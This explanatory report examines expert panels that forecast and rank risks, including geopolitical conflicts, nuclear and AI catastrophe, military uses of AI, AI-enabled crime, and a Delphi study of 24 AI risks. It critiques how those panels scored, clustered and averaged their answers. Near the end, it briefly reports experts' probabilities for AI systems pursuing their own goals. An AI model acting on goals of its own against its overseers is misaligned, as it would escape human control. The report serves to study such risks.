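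A hopeful forecast about a new technology may contribute to its own success, because people work to develop new technologies and Japan's surveys help to inform government research policy. A warning is meant to prevent what it forecasts. If a panel ranks an engineered pandemic first, governments pay for better laboratories and vaccines, and no pandemic follows, the outcome alone doesn't show whether the panel was wrong or was right about the risk and helped to prevent it.

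Forecasts of disasters are hard to check, mainly because disasters are rare. Suppose a panel gives each of 20 independent disasters a 2 per cent chance of happening within ten years. If the panel is right, there is a 67 per cent chance that none of them will happen. If the true chance of each is only 0.2 per cent, so that the panel has exaggerated tenfold, the chance that none will happen is 96 per cent. Ten years without a disaster would therefore be only slight evidence that the panel had exaggerated. A tenfold error would be obvious in a survey of hundreds of technology topics, most of which do happen in some form.

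A realisation rate also doesn't measure how much harm each event would cause, so a panel could be right about the probability of every event on its list and still rank them in the wrong order.

### The thirty conflicts of 2026

The Preventive Priorities Survey avoids some of these problems, because its respondents rate likelihood over a single year and many of its contingencies are fairly common kinds of event. In the 2026 results, published by Stares, respondents rated eight contingencies as highly likely, 20 as moderately likely (an even chance) and two as unlikely.

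If those ratings are read literally, with a 50 per cent chance for each of the 28 likelier contingencies, 14 should happen on average. Putting the eight most likely at 75 per cent raises the average to 16. These averages hold even if one conflict makes another more likely, but such links affect how far the actual total is likely to be from the average. If the 28 events were independent and each had an even chance, there would be a less than 2 per cent chance of eight or fewer happening, so a total that low would be strong evidence that the ratings were too high. It would be weaker evidence if the events were connected. Six of the contingencies are Middle Eastern conflicts involving Israel, and one regional war or peace agreement could affect most of them together.

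Nobody can do the full count without first deciding what each contingency means. Three cases show how much depends on that.

Respondents considered it highly likely that American operations against criminal groups would escalate to direct strikes in Venezuela and destabilise the government of Nicolás Maduro. On 3 January 2026, American forces struck targets in and around Caracas and captured Maduro, whose vice-president then took over. This was a clear success for the survey but not a very surprising one, because an American aircraft carrier was already on its way to the Caribbean when the experts answered in November. A fair test of their skill would compare their forecasts with those of people who had only read the news that month.

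Respondents gave renewed armed conflict between Iran and Israel an even chance. Israel and the United States began bombing Iran on 28 February. As worded, the contingency also requires the conflict to result from Iran's efforts to rebuild its nuclear programme and its network of allied armed groups. A strict judge would have to decide whether it did, which the governments involved dispute, but most people would count the contingency as having happened.

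**An AI-enabled cyberattack.** Respondents also gave an even chance to a highly disruptive, AI-enabled attack on critical infrastructure in the United States. According to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026), the FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. The warning supports the experts' general concern but doesn't establish whether such an attack occurred, since attackers can target a power company without disrupting the power supply, and the conveners never defined "highly disruptive". A threshold such as the loss of electricity or water to at least 100,000 people for a day would have made the forecast much easier to check.

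Many other contingencies have the same weakness. About half of the thirty describe existing violence that grows, intensifies or escalates, as in Sudan, Myanmar and northern Mozambique. Wars rarely stay the same, so a judge who wants to find some escalation during the year usually can. The conveners could instead ask whether a named database will record at least 20 per cent more deaths in northern Mozambique in 2026 than in 2025. Without such a threshold, it is hard to interpret Stares's estimate that about nine of the previous year's ten or so top concerns had come true.

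Even with perfect definitions, the survey would be of little use for judging its respondents' skill. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 either way. Twenty of the thirty contingencies have a rating that means "an even chance", so each would score 0.25 whether or not it happened.

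Only two contingencies were rated low, American strikes in Mexico and a clash in the South China Sea, which is too few to show whether highly rated contingencies happen more often than low-rated ones. The conveners had already removed those they considered implausible. That is sensible for a list of priorities, but it also removed most of the forecasts that would have shown whether the experts can recognise unlikely events. The impact ratings can't be scored, because they describe which interests a conflict would threaten rather than how much measurable harm it would cause.

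### Experts and trained forecasters on catastrophe

The most direct comparison of specialists with skilled generalists is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. It had 80 experts, many of them specialists in AI, nuclear war, biology or climate, and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. For several months they gave probabilities, wrote down their reasons and argued in teams, with prizes for good forecasts and persuasive arguments. The table shows their median answers for the period up to 2100, as reported in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023). For nuclear weapons and AI, the expert figures come only from specialists in that subject. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

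| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% |
| AI catastrophe | 2.1% | 12% |
| Human extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Human extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters in every row, by a factor of two for nuclear catastrophe and about eight for extinction from AI. Both groups thought AI more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction, but for catastrophes the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and the experts put AI first. A government deciding which catastrophe to prepare for would therefore have received opposite advice from two well-qualified panels, even though both had given careful probabilities rather than ratings on a vague scale.

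Months of argument did not close the gap either. Panellists in a typical Delphi study move towards each other after seeing the median once, but the participants here mostly kept their views despite having far more time and detailed reasons from the other side. This makes it less plausible that good arguments are the main cause of the quick convergence in Delphi studies, though people may also hold their views about extinction more firmly than their guesses about telephones.

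The institute found a similar difference in another study, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024). It asked 110 experts and 41 experienced forecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people by 2045. The median estimate was 5 per cent for the experts and 1 per cent for the forecasters.

The gap has reasonable explanations that favour each side. People who fear a danger are more likely to study it for a living, so specialists may start out more worried than the evidence warrants. Specialists also know about failures that outsiders have never heard of, such as false alarms in nuclear warning systems. Superforecasters tend to start from how often similar things have happened, which has worked well on ordinary political questions but gives little guidance about a technology with no precedent.

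In 2025 the institute scored the tournament's short-term questions, whose answers were by then known. Overall, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters' median forecast for when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. It happened in July 2025. This should reduce confidence in the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk from AI, at least where those estimates depended on slow progress. It doesn't show that the experts' 3 per cent was right, because extinction would require more than faster progress. The institute also found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of extinction risk, so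 weighting participants by their records would not have settled the dispute.

### Forecasts by AI systems

AI systems now forecast about as well as very good human forecasters on questions resolved within a few months. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasters on Metaculus, a website where people and programs publish probabilities. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was also small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points. In September, AI systems took the first two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI system had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026).

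For conveners of risk panels, the main attraction of AI forecasters is that they can answer thousands of questions at low cost, whereas a human panel can answer perhaps 50 carefully. Conveners could therefore break a vague item into dozens of defined events, or put the same question in several wordings to see how much the answer depends on them. They could also test an AI system on far more questions with known or soon-to-be-known answers than Dalkey's students faced, which would make it easier to separate skill from luck. These questions would have to concern events after the system's training, since otherwise it might reproduce answers from its training data.

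AI can also assist human panellists. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, gave some of their 991 participants an AI assistant built for forecasting, while a control group used a weaker model that offered no forecasts. The assistants improved accuracy by roughly a quarter. This is only indirect evidence about what a current system would add to a Delphi study, because the systems tested are long out of date and the participants answered individually. A current system could collect evidence before the first round or set out the best case against the group's median before the second.

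If the panellists in a Delphi survey all consult the same AI assistant, they may arrive at similar answers before seeing each other's, and an anonymous questionnaire would not prevent this. Schoenegger and colleagues looked for this effect and found no consistent sign that their assistants had made the combined forecast worse. But their participants had less reason to defer to the assistant than panellists would today, when the best systems match professional forecasters. Conveners could ask for a first answer without AI and a second with it, and publish both.

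As with Cooke's calibration questions, though, an AI system's skill on questions resolved within a summer may not carry over to rare or distant dangers, such as a nuclear war by 2045.

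## Panels that ranked military and criminal uses of AI

Researchers in London and Hamburg ran two panels, in 2019 and 2021, that rated items mostly about people using AI for crime or war. Both panels predate ChatGPT, and AI has changed so much since then that their rankings are out of date. Their methods are still worth studying because both teams described them in detail and turned ratings into rankings in very different ways.

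### Twelve military technologies

Favaro, Renic and Kühn (2022), in *Negative Multiplicity*, asked 30 experts how twelve emerging technologies could affect nuclear stability and the laws of war up to 2040. The Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg published the study, and the German foreign ministry funded it. The team chose the technologies from a review of the literature, so the experts had no say in the list. Four of the twelve were uses of AI:

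- *Command and surveillance.* AI analyses intelligence, gives early warning and recommends courses of action.
- *Weapons.* AI helps to find, track and strike people or equipment.
- *Cyber operations.* AI detects, defends against or carries out attacks on computer systems.
- *Information warfare.* AI produces deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio) and other false material, or helps to detect it.

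The other eight were two uses of quantum technology, anti-satellite weapons, hypersonic missiles, directed-energy weapons such as lasers, physical and cognitive enhancement of soldiers, and synthetic biology.

The experts answered 54 questions about each technology. Fifteen were about its maturity in the United States, Russia and China. For nine of those, experts rated maturity in 2021, 2030 and 2040 from 1 (basic principles observed) to 9 (proven in operation), and for the other six they wrote comments. The remaining 39 questions were about impact. Experts answered these on a scale from 0 ("to no extent") to 5 ("to a very high extent") and could explain each rating.

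| Outcome | Definition | Impact questions | Example, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race stability | States have no incentive to enlarge or improve their nuclear forces | 11 | How far could the technology harm arms control agreements between the United States and Russia? |
| Crisis stability | States have no incentive to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis | 10 | How far could it reduce the time for decisions? |
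| Humanitarian principles | Armed forces respect legal and moral limits, such as sparing civilians | 18 | How far could it weaken compliance with the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants? |

These are direct questions, which avoid the tendency to agree that agree-disagree statements encourage. Thirty-two of them came in pairs, so experts gave separate ratings for how much a technology could increase the time for decisions and how much it could reduce that time. On a single scale from "harmful" to "helpful", an expert who expected large effects in both directions would have had to choose the middle, just like someone who expected no effect.

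The seven unpaired questions were less balanced. Three concerned only the United States: its possible advantages over Russia, its possible advantages over China, and its military spending. None asked about Russian or Chinese advantages over the United States. All 30 experts were based in Western Europe or North America, and Favaro and colleagues acknowledged that many of the benefits they named amounted to a stronger position for the United States and its allies.

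The word "could" in every impact question also limits what the scores mean. An expert who thinks AI could badly disrupt nuclear command systems but probably won't has no way to record on the scale that the disruption is unlikely. The scores can therefore rank technologies by the size of their possible effects. They are not probabilities, although the study's subtitle calls the exercise forecasting.

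### Why one technology can help and harm

For each technology and outcome, the team compared the average score for strengthening with the average score for weakening.

| Use of AI | Arms race stability | Crisis stability | Humanitarian principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command and surveillance | Strengthens | Strengthens | Weakens |
| Weapons | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
| Cyber operations | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
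| Information warfare | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |

Command and surveillance has mixed results because the three outcomes depend on different things. Better analysis could show leaders what an opponent is really doing, making escalation by mistake less likely, and could help verify arms control agreements. But the same system could pick the wrong targets and leave it unclear who was responsible for the deaths, a humanitarian failure even if no nuclear power felt threatened.

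The experts' comments also show disagreement within single outcomes. Some feared that in a crisis officers would trust a machine's output uncritically or have less time to think. The positive result for crisis stability reflects both hopes and fears of this kind, and the margin may be small, because this technology's strengthening and weakening scores were the closest of all twelve.

The experts were more pessimistic about the other three uses, but not entirely negative. Drone swarms could support a first strike meant to disarm a nuclear opponent, and leaders who can fight with fewer casualties may be more willing to go to war. AI could find and repair weaknesses in nuclear command systems, or help an attacker exploit them. In information warfare, experts doubted that a deepfake of a president ordering a nuclear launch would cause a real launch, since several checks would have to fail. They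 worried more that officials would no longer agree on what to believe, and that a misled public would press officials to act quickly.

A table of "strengthens" and "weakens" leaves out the size of each effect. The experts gave synthetic biology by far the worst score for humanitarian principles, yet by the same method it counts as strengthening crisis stability. An engineered disease probably has little effect on a state's incentive to use nuclear weapons first, so both scores behind that label may have been low, and a small difference between them could have decided it. Anyone ranking the twelve technologies would have to decide how much a small gain in one column offsets a large harm in another, and Favaro and colleagues did not ask the experts to make that trade-off.

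### How 8,000 ratings became five clusters

The experts supplied about 8,000 of a possible 17,280 ratings (30 experts × 12 technologies × 48 questions), so on average only about 14 experts answered each question about a technology. This was partly by design, as the team had recruited people who felt able to assess at least five of the technologies and encouraged them to skip the rest. The team filled in the missing values before the analysis but did not explain how.

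To find technologies with similar effects, the team used a standard algorithm called k-means clustering:

1. The analyst describes each technology by its 48 average ratings, which serve as coordinates.
2. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, here five, and the program places that many starting points at random.
3. The program assigns each technology to the nearest point.
4. It moves each point to the average position of the technologies assigned to it.
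5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the points stop moving.

With only two questions, technologies rated (4, 1) and (4, 2) would be 1 unit apart, while one rated (1, 4) would be about 4.2 units from the first. The program would tend to group the first two, regardless of how physically similar the technologies are.

That is how AI for information warfare joined anti-satellite weapons, hypersonic missiles and directed-energy weapons in the cluster that most worried the experts. Officials who regulate each kind of hardware separately might miss this similarity. The other three uses of AI formed a second, less helpful cluster. It combines command and surveillance, which the experts thought could strengthen both kinds of stability, with weapons and cyber operations, which they thought would weaken both. The study lists the cluster's impact on arms races as "low-high", which is too broad to be of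 much use to officials.

The evidence for exactly five clusters is also modest. Favaro and colleagues grouped only twelve technologies, using 48 ratings for each, and acknowledged that choosing the number of clusters involves trial and error. Their silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are, was below 0.5, where 1 would mean perfect separation. They considered this reasonable and found other checks reassuring. Nine of the 48 ratings measured maturity on a longer scale than the others, so if the team did not adjust for this, the clusters partly reflect how advanced each technology was.

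An earlier study shows how much the groups depend on the list of technologies and the questions asked. *Emerging technologies and nuclear stability* (Favaro, 2021) sorted ten technologies into four clusters. It grouped AI-powered cyber operations with hypersonic missiles because both could shorten the time for decisions, and deepfakes with satellite jamming because both distort information. Directed-energy weapons were in their own cluster. A year later, all three of these groupings had changed.

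For almost every technology, the experts' maturity ratings were closer together for the future than for the present. They expected all twelve technologies to be usable on the battlefield by 2040 in all three countries, and their ratings for AI in cyber operations were identical for 2030 and 2040. The closer agreement is more likely a ceiling effect than a sign that the experts knew more about the future, since a technology cannot go above 9 once it is proven in operation. Favaro and colleagues also suspected that naming 2040 as the end date had led experts to assume everything would be ready by then. They cited work by Kott and Perconti, who found that military technology forecasts from the 1990s had been fairly accurate overall, but less so for technologies that collect and process information, a group that includes AI.

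### Sorting crimes into a grid

The London panel had to compare crimes as different as art forgery and terrorism. Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues (2020), in *AI-enabled future crime*, first collected examples from research papers, news reports and fiction, which they treated as a guide to current anxieties. They tagged the examples by the technology or weakness involved and merged the tags into four themes, such as fake content and autonomous vehicles. The panel's 31 members met in February 2019 at a two-day workshop organised with University College London's Dawes Centre for Future Crime. Fourteen came from universities, ten from police, defence and government, and seven from companies.

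The delegates worked in groups of four to six and could add crimes of their own. They looked up to 15 years ahead, and an act didn't have to be illegal yet to count. Each group rated the crimes on four criteria:

- *Harm* to victims or society, assuming that the crime succeeds.
- *Profit* for the criminal, including non-financial aims such as spreading terror.
- *Achievability*, given the technology, data and skills the crime requires.
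- *Difficulty of defeat*, meaning how hard the crime is to prevent, detect or make unprofitable.

The groups used a simplified form of Q-sorting. The British psychologist William Stephenson introduced the method in the 1930s to study people's viewpoints, by having them sort statements according to how well each matched their own opinion. Each London group had a separate grid for each criterion, with 16 squares in seven columns:

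| Column score | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of places | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Delegates wrote each crime on a sticky note and moved the notes around as new crimes came up. The grid has only one place at the top, which avoids ceiling effects. Its shape also saves effort, because sorters concentrate on the extremes and order the middle only roughly.

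However, a crime's place on the grid shows only how it compares with the others. In a British study of flood protection, *Is the coastal future green, grey or hybrid?*, participants sorted 44 statements from +5 to −5, and a negative place did not necessarily mean that they disagreed. Likewise, a crime at −3 for harm may still be terrible. The London delegates put AI-assisted stalking low on harm because each case affects one person, but they acknowledged that it can be extremely damaging. Like any ranking, the grid also does not show how far apart the crimes are.

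The crimes also didn't all fit on one grid, which had only 16 squares. Caldwell and colleagues give the final number of crimes as 18 but describe 20. The averages therefore combine positions from grids with different contents, even though a score of +1 among mild crimes doesn't mean the same as +1 among severe ones.

### Combining the four orders

After the workshop, the researchers merged crimes that were nearly the same, such as drone swarms and autonomous attack drones, and averaged the groups' column scores. They rescaled the averages so that each criterion had a mean of 0 and the same spread. They then gave each crime a combined score:

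minimum of (achievability + difficulty of defeat) and (harm + profit)

The first sum stands for how likely the crime is to succeed and the second for how bad it would be. The ranking uses the lower of the two, so a crime ranks highly only if both sums are high. The two crimes below are invented.

| | Harm | Profit | Achievability | Difficulty of defeat | Success sum | Impact sum | London score | Total of all four |
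|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone fraud | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Engineered market crash | 1.8 | 1.2 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 |

Phone fraud ranks higher under the London rule, and the market crash ranks higher if all four scores are added together. Neither rule calculates expected harm, but the London rule ranks unlikely catastrophes especially low, because no amount of harm can make up for a low success sum. The delegates rated a crime like the market crash, the use of AI trading to damage an economy, as very harmful and profitable but hard to achieve, and it ended up in the middle band.

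Counting profit as part of a crime's impact is also odd. A criminal's profit is mainly a motive, so it makes the crime more likely, and the victim's loss should already be counted as harm. Delegates rated phishing messages tailored to each victim and large-scale blackmail as highly profitable, but thought the phishing would do only slightly more harm than average and the blackmail only average harm. If profit hadn't counted towards impact, both crimes would probably have dropped out of the top group.

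That group contained six crimes. Audio and video impersonation ranked first, and the others were driverless vehicles used as weapons, tailored phishing, attacks on AI systems that control things such as power supplies, large-scale blackmail, and AI-written fake news. Forgery of art and music ranked last overall. News coverage may have influenced the order. During the workshop, newspapers reported that the developers of a new AI text generator thought it might be too dangerous to release, and Caldwell and colleagues cite the story to support the high achievability score for fake news.

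University College London's *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020) named a single top threat, but Caldwell and colleagues sorted the crimes into only eight levels, to avoid false precision, and warned that crimes at the same level are of comparable concern. They also suggested prioritising crimes that are very harmful but fairly easy to defeat. By that standard, defences against attack drones, which were in the middle band, might deserve funding before defences against deepfakes, because physical barriers can stop many drones and nobody knew of a reliable defence against deepfakes.

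### Interactions and hidden disagreement

Both panels rated items one at a time, although criminals and armed forces combine tools. A cloned voice can make a phishing message or a blackmail threat more convincing, so part of the danger of impersonation comes from its use in crimes that the London team ranked separately. Delegates thought that "online eviction", or cutting someone off from essential online services, would matter more as an addition to other crimes than on its own, but a single rank cannot show that difference.

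The Hamburg team was more interested in how technologies interact, and it used the term "negative multiplicity" for the harmful effects of many technologies arriving together. The experts rated each technology separately, and the clusters group technologies with similar ratings, so they don't show whether those technologies would add to each other's effects, cancel them out or not interact at all. Better evidence of interactions comes from the experts' written comments, in which they expected, for example, that a disinformation campaign would be more likely to accompany a missile strike or cyberattack than to replace one.

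Asking about every combination would be impractical. Twelve technologies form 66 pairs, so asking the 39 impact questions about each pair would mean 2,574 questions per expert, even without groups of three. Letting experts choose the combinations can leave out larger groups. For *Securing converged technologies*, a study for the British government, Dwyer and Brough (2025) asked 20 specialists, mostly in cyber security, which technologies might combine to affect their field. The specialists named nine pairs, such as AI with biotechnology, but no groups of three or more, and many relied on lists already published by NATO and the European Union. It might be better to give a panel a few detailed scenarios in which several technologies are used at once. Favaro and colleagues recommended exercises of this kind.

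The designs also hide different kinds of disagreement. In Hamburg, a different subset of experts rated each technology, so a difference between two technologies' scores may partly reflect how harsh or lenient their raters were. Q-sorting avoids this because every group has to use the same columns. The Hamburg report gives an average for each impact question, which can hide disagreement among the experts.

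In London, each group discussed a crime until it reached a joint position, so the scores don't show individual dissent. The organisers also mixed professions in every group, which helped delegates learn from each other but makes it impossible to check whether police officers and computer scientists ranked the crimes differently. Differences between the groups are also hard to interpret. Caldwell and colleagues said they had too little data to analyse them, and they refer to six groups in the text but five in the caption to their main chart.

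### Impersonation and cyberattack since the London workshop

American crime figures allow a partial check on the top-ranked crime. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counted 22,364 complaints that involved AI, with losses of $893 million, about 4 per cent of the $20.9 billion in losses reported to the bureau's internet crime centre in 2025. The average loss per AI-related complaint was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints.

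One of the London delegates' main examples was a criminal who imitates someone's child on a video call to get money from an elderly parent. American victims reported losing just over $5 million in 2025 to scams that used a cloned voice to imitate a relative in trouble, according to PPC Land's *AI linked fraud costs Americans 893 million FBI reports for 2025*. AI-related losses were much larger for investment scams, at $632 million, and for fraud in which criminals pose as executives or suppliers in messages to a business, at more than $30 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

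These figures don't show that the panel was wrong to put impersonation first. Some investment scams also use deepfakes, and the FBI sorts losses by type of fraud, not by AI technique. The true amounts may also be higher, because victims can report AI only if they notice it. Investment scams cost $8.6 billion in all, which iTnews takes as a sign that most victims don't notice the AI. But many of those scams may not have used AI, and the reports don't show how many did.

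The delegates' reasoning about profit has held up less well. They rated profit as the weakest feature of impersonation, partly because they expected individuals to be easier targets than institutions. In a case described in Northumbria University's *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime*, an employee of a company in Hong Kong transferred $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of senior executives. That is about five times the total reported American losses to fake relatives in 2025. Impersonation may also cause harm without immediate financial loss. National Law Review's *FBI Warns of Increase in AI-Generated Impersonations of Senior U.S. Officials* (2025) describes a December 2025 alert about people who used AI-generated voice messages to pose as senior American officials and asked for documents and login codes as well as money.

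The panel's middle ranking for "learning-based cyber attacks" now looks too low. Delegates imagined AI that could probe many systems in parallel and tailor an attack to each. They considered this harmful and profitable but were less sure that criminals could do it. According to an FBI notice reported in Habertürk's *FBI'dan siber saldırı uyarısı*, hackers have used an AI tool called ARTEX since at least August 2026 against banks, governments, energy companies, hospitals and others. With it, an intruder can go from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. An October operation using ARTEX included login attempts against more than 2,250 organisations' or customers' systems. The FBI has also warned of AI-powered tools that carry out several stages of an intrusion with limited human involvement (Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*).

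The delegates' doubts may have been reasonable in 2019, but the delegates gave each crime a single achievability score covering 15 years. A crime that was impractical at the start and routine halfway through therefore had to get an intermediate score, which then limited its overall ranking under the London rule. The Hamburg team's separate maturity ratings for 2021, 2030 and 2040 handle change over time better. Its experts already considered AI for cyber operations one of the most deployable of the twelve technologies in 2021.

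## The 272-expert ranking of 24 AI risks

Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 specialists, a much larger panel than those in London and Hamburg, to compare AI risks of every kind, from biased hiring software to engineered weapons. They ran their Delphi study from September to November 2025 and published it in June 2026. The team asked for probabilities, which avoided much of the ambiguity of agree-disagree surveys, but the ranking still depends heavily on how they defined harm and averaged the answers.

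### The panel and its list

The core team of five came from the University of Queensland and MIT's FutureTech research group. They emailed experts from their database, asked them to nominate colleagues, approached others through professional networks, and published a form for volunteers. Panellists needed either two years' experience in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk.

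The team invited 826 people by email or after a nomination, and 163 of them (20 per cent) completed the survey. The other hundred or so panellists therefore came through networks or volunteered. The panel covered 37 countries, but 79 per cent of those who gave a region were in Europe or North America. Only nine said they worked for a leading AI company and 12 for a government, compared with 102 at universities.

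The 24 risks come from *The AI Risk Repository* by Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), a database that sorts risks from earlier publications into seven domains. By the latest count, it holds 1,725 risks from 74 publications. In their design notes, Saeri and colleagues say they chose this list partly because its categories were meant not to overlap. Some do overlap, and Slattery and colleagues put each risk in the category where it fitted best.

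Panellists rated only risks in their own subjects, so each rated about eight of the 24 on average. Lack of transparency in AI systems had the most raters (163) and environmental harm the fewest (34).

In the second and third rounds, panellists saw charts of the group's answers and the comments behind them. In the feedback example the team published, an AI system wrote the summary introducing the comments, and one panellist disputed a sentence of it in a later comment. The survey filled in each panellist's earlier answers automatically, which saved time but made keeping an answer easier than changing it. In all, 214 panellists (79 per cent) completed the three rounds. The paper doesn't compare the final results with the first round's, so readers can't tell how much the feedback changed panellists' answers.

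### From 100 points to a severity score

Panellists answered the 100-point severity question twice for each risk, first assuming "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and then assuming "pragmatic mitigations", with cost-effective additional measures. MIT FutureTech reproduces the question on its online dashboard.

The team defined each level for ten kinds of harm. Three of them were:

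| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
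| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

The other kinds of harm were toxic content, unequal treatment, loss of rights, loss of privacy, and damage to infrastructure, property and the environment. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, panellists were to use the highest level reached by any one kind.

To get an expert's expected severity, the analyst multiplies the number of each level by the share of points on it and adds up the results. Here are two invented experts:

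| Level | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 points | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 5 |
| 3 | 30 | 75 |
| 4 | 25 | 20 |
| 5 | 15 | 0 |

A's expected severity is (1 × 0.10) + (2 × 0.20) + (3 × 0.30) + (4 × 0.25) + (5 × 0.15) = 3.15. B's is the same, (2 × 0.05) + (3 × 0.75) + (4 × 0.20) = 3.15, even though A puts the chance of catastrophe at 15 per cent and B puts it at zero.

Averaging the level numbers brings back the problem Stevens described, because the numbers are only codes. Level 5 is one step above level 4, but its minimum death toll is about 10,000 times as high. If each level were counted as its minimum death toll, A's answers would imply about 150,000 expected deaths and B's about 21.

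The probability of catastrophe is the more informative of the two figures because it doesn't depend on the codes. But it leaves out lesser harms and doesn't distinguish large catastrophes from far larger ones.

### The top five and their intervals

Saeri and colleagues ranked the risks by mean severity under business as usual. The table gives their top five and the probability of catastrophe from each in both scenarios. The last figure for false information comes from PPC Land.

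| Risk | Raters | Mean severity | Catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | Catastrophe, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
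| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 7% |

Competitive dynamics means companies or states racing to build and use AI, and power centralisation means AI concentrating wealth and control in a few hands. False information covers errors that AI systems spread inadvertently, while deliberate disinformation is a separate risk on the list.

The intervals show how far each average might move with a different set of similar experts. They are calculated by bootstrapping, in which the analyst draws a new panel at random from the real one, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculates the average. After many repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the averages form the interval. The interval doesn't account for errors shared by the whole panel, so it isn't the probable range of the true danger.

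The five risks may differ in probability even though all five intervals include 17.5 per cent, because two averages can differ reliably when their intervals overlap. An interval around the gap between two averages is a better check. For dangerous capabilities and false information, the gap is 8.7 points. Their intervals extend about 4.75 and 4.6 points either side of the average, so if the errors are independent, the margin for the gap is √(4.75² + 4.6²), or 6.6 points. The gap is then between about 2 and 15 points, so the panel probably thought false information less likely to cause catastrophe than dangerous capabilities.

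The same calculation gives a gap of 0.5 points, plus or minus 7.8, between "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", so their order is not meaningful. Only two of the ten pairs in the table have a gap larger than its margin of error. False information ranks lower in both, though its gap with weapons and cyberattacks only just exceeds the margin. The calculation is rough because many of the experts rated several risks.

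The differences in mean severity are even less meaningful. The top three are tied, and only 0.05 separates first place from fifth. If individual experts' scores typically varied by about 0.6 points (a cautious guess), an average from 80 raters would be uncertain by 0.13 either way.

Ranking the risks by probability of catastrophe would also have pushed false information out of the top five. PPC Land reports a probability of 17 per cent for environmental harm. The probability for AI systems pursuing their own goals fell by eight points to 9 per cent with mitigations, so it too must have started at about 17 per cent. Both are higher than the probability for false information.

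### What a 21 per cent average can hide

The 21 per cent figure is the average probability that panellists gave to the "Catastrophic" level. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's web page *Severity & Concern* describes these figures as the percentage who "chose Catastrophic", but nobody chose a single level. The average would be 21 per cent if every expert said 21 per cent, or if eight out of ten said 5 per cent and the other two said 85.

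The real answers were probably closer to the second case. With 84 raters, an interval as wide as the one for weapons and cyberattacks implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of nearly 30 points. Since the average was 21 and no answer could be below zero, many answers must have been low and some very high. Saeri and colleagues confirm that experts differed most about how likely catastrophe was.

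The choice of average therefore matters. In the invented case, the mean is 21 per cent but the median is 5 per cent. The study's best-known finding, that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophe within five years, is based on means, and the medians may well be lower. The 2022 forecasting tournament reported medians and defined catastrophe far more strictly, so its much lower figures can't be compared directly with these. The study's team has published the data, so others could rank the risks by median.

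The question format may also have raised the low figures. Dividing 100 points among five boxes encourages people to put something in each. A panellist who had no idea and put 20 points in every box would have recorded a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, about the same as the panel's average for the most dangerous risks.

In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers warn against combining the risks as if they were independent, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may affect one another. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent.

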